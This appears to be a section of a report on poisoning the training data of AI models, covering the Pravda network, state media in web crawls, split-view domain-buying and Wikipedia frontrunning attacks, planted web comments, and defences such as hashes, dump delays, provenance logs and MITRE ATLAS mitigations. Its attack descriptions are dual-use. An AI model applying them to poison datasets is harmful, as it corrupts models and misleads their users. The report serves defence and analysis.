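Pravda is a network of pro-Russian websites that pose as news outlets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of an open language model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed to flood the training data of language models and expected few human readers. The model's developers were concerned enough to filter Russian state propaganda out of their data. Hershkovitz concludes that the network successfully poisons training data, citing chatbots that gave no warning about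 its content and more than 1,900 Wikipedia links to its sites. Neither source shows that the articles changed a model through training.

The best evidence that governments can influence models through training concerns ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces state-coordinated media from open training datasets through pretraining experiments to commercial models. The models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers also studied China in detail. Chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, according to UC San Diego's summary of the work.

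State media can make up a large part of the available text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured its share of web data in the FineWeb collections, which developers use to train language models, and found up to 17.8% for Uyghur. Governments mostly produce this material to influence people, so it doesn't count as data poisoning unless they also intend it to change models. But its presence in training data suggests that someone who publishes enough text can shift a model's answers without a backdoor.

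Chatbots can also repeat false claims that were never in their training data, because many search the web before answering. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An operator can correct such an error by removing the page from the search results, but a poisoned model may need retraining.

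At least one group is openly trying to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers want to damage AI models in general, which the results of Halder and colleagues suggest would require poisoning a substantial share of the training data. It is unclear how many websites have joined or whether any poisoned code has reached a trained model.

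Malware in downloaded files is a separate problem, because it attacks the computer that opens the file, whether or not anyone trains a model. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face in May 2026, though this case didn't involve a dataset.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of someone planting a backdoor in a deployed model through a public dataset. Vectra AI, a security company, found no survey or analyst figure for how often data poisoning occurs. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because backdoors are easy to miss.

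## Which defences work, and what does each leave open?

A maintainer could prevent split-view poisoning by distributing the images themselves, as the makers of the YFCC100M image collection did, but storage costs, privacy and copyright usually rule that out. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image instead.

### Checking each image against a hash

The check has three steps:

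1. When the maintainer first collects an image, they compute its hash with a standard function called SHA-256 and publish the result next to the address and caption.
2. Later, a user's download software fetches whatever the address now delivers and computes the hash again.
3. If the two hashes match, the software keeps the image. Otherwise it discards it.

There is no known practical way to make a different image with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can therefore remove images from future downloads but can't replace them.

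A hash check also rejects harmless changes. A website may recompress, crop or resize an image, or upload a sharper version, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. The researchers had searched this dataset for real attacks and found nothing worse than a squatter's advertisements, so nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless.

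The losses can also build up quickly. About nine months after LAION-400M's release, the researchers counted 183 million changed images, or 45% of the dataset.

Governments have endorsed hash checks despite this drawback. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. To counter split-view poisoning, the agencies recommend that curators publish hashes and that users discard any data that fails the check. They also recommend that curators periodically download their own datasets again, review anything that has changed, and remove or flag it. CISA's 22 May announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure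 to review the guidance.

A curator could recover much of the lost data by reviewing the changed images and publishing new hashes for those with harmless changes. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this would require reviewing 1.8 million images, so software would have to do most of the reviewing. The software would need to distinguish resized images from replaced ones.

Perceptual hashes depend on how an image looks rather than on its exact bits, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same or a very similar value. The COYO-700M dataset includes them. They should catch a domain squatter's advertisement, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would retain more data but would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

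### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six of the ten datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION had already released a version of LAION-5B with hashes, but these covered only each image's URL and caption. A split-view attacker replaces the image without changing either, so those hashes would still have matched.

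Hashes can reveal only changes made after the maintainer computed them. The original files of LAION-400M no longer exist, so its hashes presumably come from a later download, and any image that an attacker had replaced before that download would pass the check.

Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two of the older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had cryptographic hashes before the study, but neither came with official download software. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run the check as a separate step.

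The larger datasets are easier to protect because most people download them with the same tool, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to it, which protects users only if they turn it on and their dataset includes image hashes. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, did not include image hashes. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in each.

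These adoption figures date from the paper's 2024 revision, and practice may have changed since. The 2025 guidance still describes LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable, but the agencies took their prices from the 2023 research and did not mention the hashes LAION had added. The guidance is therefore weak evidence of how many people check their downloads today.

### Giving moderators more time

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because everyone who downloads a Wikipedia dump gets the same file, including any bad edits. The defence has to come earlier, by requiring an attacker's edit to survive longer before it can enter the dump. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

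The first is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker can then no longer predict when the dump will reach a given article. In the researchers' data, a bad edit to English Wikipedia lasted 2.5 hours on average. If the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit is in place for only about a tenth of that time:

*share of articles protected ≈ 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%*

The remaining 10% is better compared with the 32% of reversions that took more than an hour, since an hour is roughly the attacker's margin of error. On that basis, random order would cut the success rate by about two-thirds. The 10% isn't comparable with the original attack's 6.5% success rate, which rests on deliberately cautious assumptions.

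English Wikipedia's dump already took nearly a day in 2022, so saving articles in random order would have added little time. On a smaller Wikipedia, random order achieves little if the whole dump takes only an hour or two, so Wikimedia would also have to slow those dumps down.

The second proposal is to make the copy, hold it for a while and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Only their reversions should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove other people's good edits. On English Wikipedia, volunteers reverted about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the copy for a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave a fifth as many bad edits in it.

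Holding the copy works even if the attacker knows exactly when the snapshot is taken. This may matter more now that Wikimedia has redesigned its exports. If all pages in the new exports share one cutoff time, the order in which a program writes them makes no difference, but a waiting period would still help. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

Neither proposal stops a determined attacker completely:

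- **Repeat edits.** The 90% figure for random order assumes that a reverted edit stays reverted. An attacker with many accounts could keep restoring it.
- **Quiet pages.** Averages hide large differences between articles, and an attacker can choose pages that few people watch or a language with few moderators.
- **Subtle changes.** Some edits may look fine to a human reader but still affect a model. The figures for reversion speed include only edits that a volunteer eventually undid, so they can't show how many bad edits nobody noticed.

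The NSA and its partners recommend both approaches but acknowledge that these depend on trusted curators who can detect malicious edits. They also advise developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but don't name anyone who does this. In principle, a developer could get much of the benefit alone, because Wikimedia exports each article's edit history. The developer could take the articles as they stood a month ago and leave out every edit that volunteers have since reverted.

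### What a record of origin adds

A matching hash means only that a file hasn't changed since someone hashed it. A file poisoned before then will still pass the check, so an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can supply valid hashes for it.

Data provenance, a record of where data came from and who changed it, is meant to help defend against poisoned datasets. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping the record in a cryptographically signed database that allows additions but no undetected changes. The publisher signs the original data, and anyone who revises it signs the new version. If a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, they add the result as a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data.

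This makes it much harder for an intruder or a dishonest employee to alter stored data unnoticed. It also helps after an attack, because if a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a developer with good records can find out which models trained on it. An AI bill of materials, a list of all the data, models and software used to build an AI system, serves the same purpose for the whole system. It narrows the search for affected models but doesn't repair them.

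A signature identifies who approved a change, but the change may still be harmful. Content credentials, which are signed metadata that records a media file's origin and edits, have a similar limit. The agencies note that users can't tell from this metadata alone whether the content is true. A patient attacker with an established account and a history of honest projects would have an excellent provenance record.

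A developer's records also need enough detail to reveal an attack. A record that states only that the team downloaded LAION-400M in August 2022 would look the same whether or not some of the images came from domains that an attacker had bought. To catch a split-view attack, the record would need to include a hash of each image as it was before the attack.

The agencies also encourage developers to require anyone who supplies a dataset or a model to certify formally that it is free of known compromised data. This protection is limited because a poisoned dataset can go unnoticed for years, so a supplier could certify one in good faith.

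Carlini and colleagues want some of this record to be public, as in certificate transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the security certificates issued for websites and spot one that shouldn't exist. A similar log for datasets would contain every address, caption and hash, so a dishonest maintainer, or an intruder in the maintainer's systems, could no longer secretly give one company a different list from everyone else's. Outsiders could also use the log to find wrong captions and expired addresses. The researchers suggest similar logs for snapshot datasets and for the download software, which an attacker could otherwise use to send malicious code to selected users.

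The simple hash check assumes that every maintainer is honest and every publisher's systems are secure. A public log would relax that assumption, but a poisoned list that goes to everyone would still enter the log, and someone would have to examine the list's contents to find the problem.

### Filtering the data itself

Web crawls depend on filtering more than other datasets do. Common Crawl has no trusted original to hash and no moderators to undo bad changes. Web pages also change so much for ordinary reasons that a large change isn't suspicious in itself.

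Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of trusting only material that appears in many places, and the NSA recommends it. For example, a developer might keep an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. But this would also discard everything that appears only once, which could be a lot of useful data. It might even favour an operation with many websites, such as the Pravda network. For organisations that lack the resources to examine the data properly, the agencies advise against using web-crawled datasets until better safeguards exist.

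The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical. Their general suggestions include removing statistical outliers before training, but poison written to resemble ordinary text may not stand out.

Some of their other advice fits poorly with what researchers have learned about backdoors:

- **Adding clean data.** The agencies suggest outnumbering a small amount of poison with more clean examples. The results of Souly and colleagues, published later in 2025, suggest that this would do little against a backdoor.
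- **Watching for sudden changes.** The agencies treat an abrupt change in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual one as a sign of ordinary drift in its inputs. A backdoor may cause neither until someone uses the trigger.
- **Combining several models.** Poison may affect only some of the models, and the others can outvote them. This is unlikely to help if all of them trained on the same poisoned dataset.

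Graf and colleagues make three more specific proposals, aimed at planted comments that pass existing filters along with the rest of the page:

- **Treat comments separately.** The software that extracts text from a page could remove comments altogether or put them through a stricter filter of their own.
- **Consider how open the page is.** A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.
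- **Compare crawls over time.** If new comments have appeared on a page since the last crawl, a developer could treat that page as riskier.

Removing comments would be the most thorough of these, if software can recognise them reliably, but it would also remove genuine discussions from the training data. Comparing crawls would keep more of the data, but it would flag a lot of harmless text because most new comments are innocent. It also can't help with a page that the crawler is visiting for the first time. The researchers did not test any of the three, so nobody knows yet how much poison or good data they would remove. None of them would catch poison that a website's owner, including someone who bought an expired domain, puts in the main text.

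A filter for suspicious formatting would be easier to build but also easier to avoid. In Graf and colleagues' main experiment, the planted text looked like a chat transcript, with labels for the user and the assistant. Before instruction tuning, this text shifted the largest model's preference by 19.0 percentage points with the labels and 18.2 points without them. After tuning, the labelled text still had a small effect on that model, but the unlabelled text had no measurable effect. Attackers can also run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it, which puts developers who publish their methods at a disadvantage, though it is unclear how large.

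Website operators could reduce the problem at its source by requiring logins, limiting how often people can post and removing repetitive comments. A large share of pages with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so changing one platform's defaults could protect many sites.

### How ATLAS classifies these defences

ATLAS calls defences "mitigations" and links each one to the techniques it helps against. Four mitigations cover the measures described here. In the table, AML.T0010 is supply-chain compromise, AML.T0010.002 is its data variant, AML.T0020 is training data poisoning and AML.T0059 is erosion of dataset integrity.

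| Mitigation | What it involves | Linked to AML.T0115.000? | Other relevant links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | Finding poisoned data and removing or repairing it before training | Yes | AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020, AML.T0059 |
| Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) | Checking the cryptographic checksum of every AI file | No | AML.T0010, AML.T0010.002 |
| AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) | Listing everything used to build an AI system | No | AML.T0010, AML.T0020 |
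| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) | Keeping a history of each dataset's sources and changes | No | AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020, AML.T0059 |

Of the four, MITRE links only AML.M0007 to the publication of poisoned datasets. Its note on the link describes repositories that inspect submissions and quarantine poisoned samples before listing a dataset. This makes sense for direct uploads, because a repository can act before developers take in the data, when developers themselves can do little.

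The split-view attack doesn't fit this description, since the attacker never submits anything to a repository. Hash checking would stop it, but the mitigation that covers hash checking, AML.M0014, isn't linked to any of the six techniques in MITRE's split-view case study. The most relevant link would be to supply-chain compromise, the step that the case study leaves out. Following the links from the case study therefore leads to data cleaning and provenance but not to hash checks. The D3FEND page for the old number, AML.T0019, doesn't help either, because MITRE has not yet defined any artifacts there from which to infer defences.

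A developer who finds AML.M0014 could still miss the attack when applying it. For a URL-list dataset, the obvious file to check is the list, but its checksum will still match after an attacker has replaced images on the domains it points to, so the developer has to check every image.
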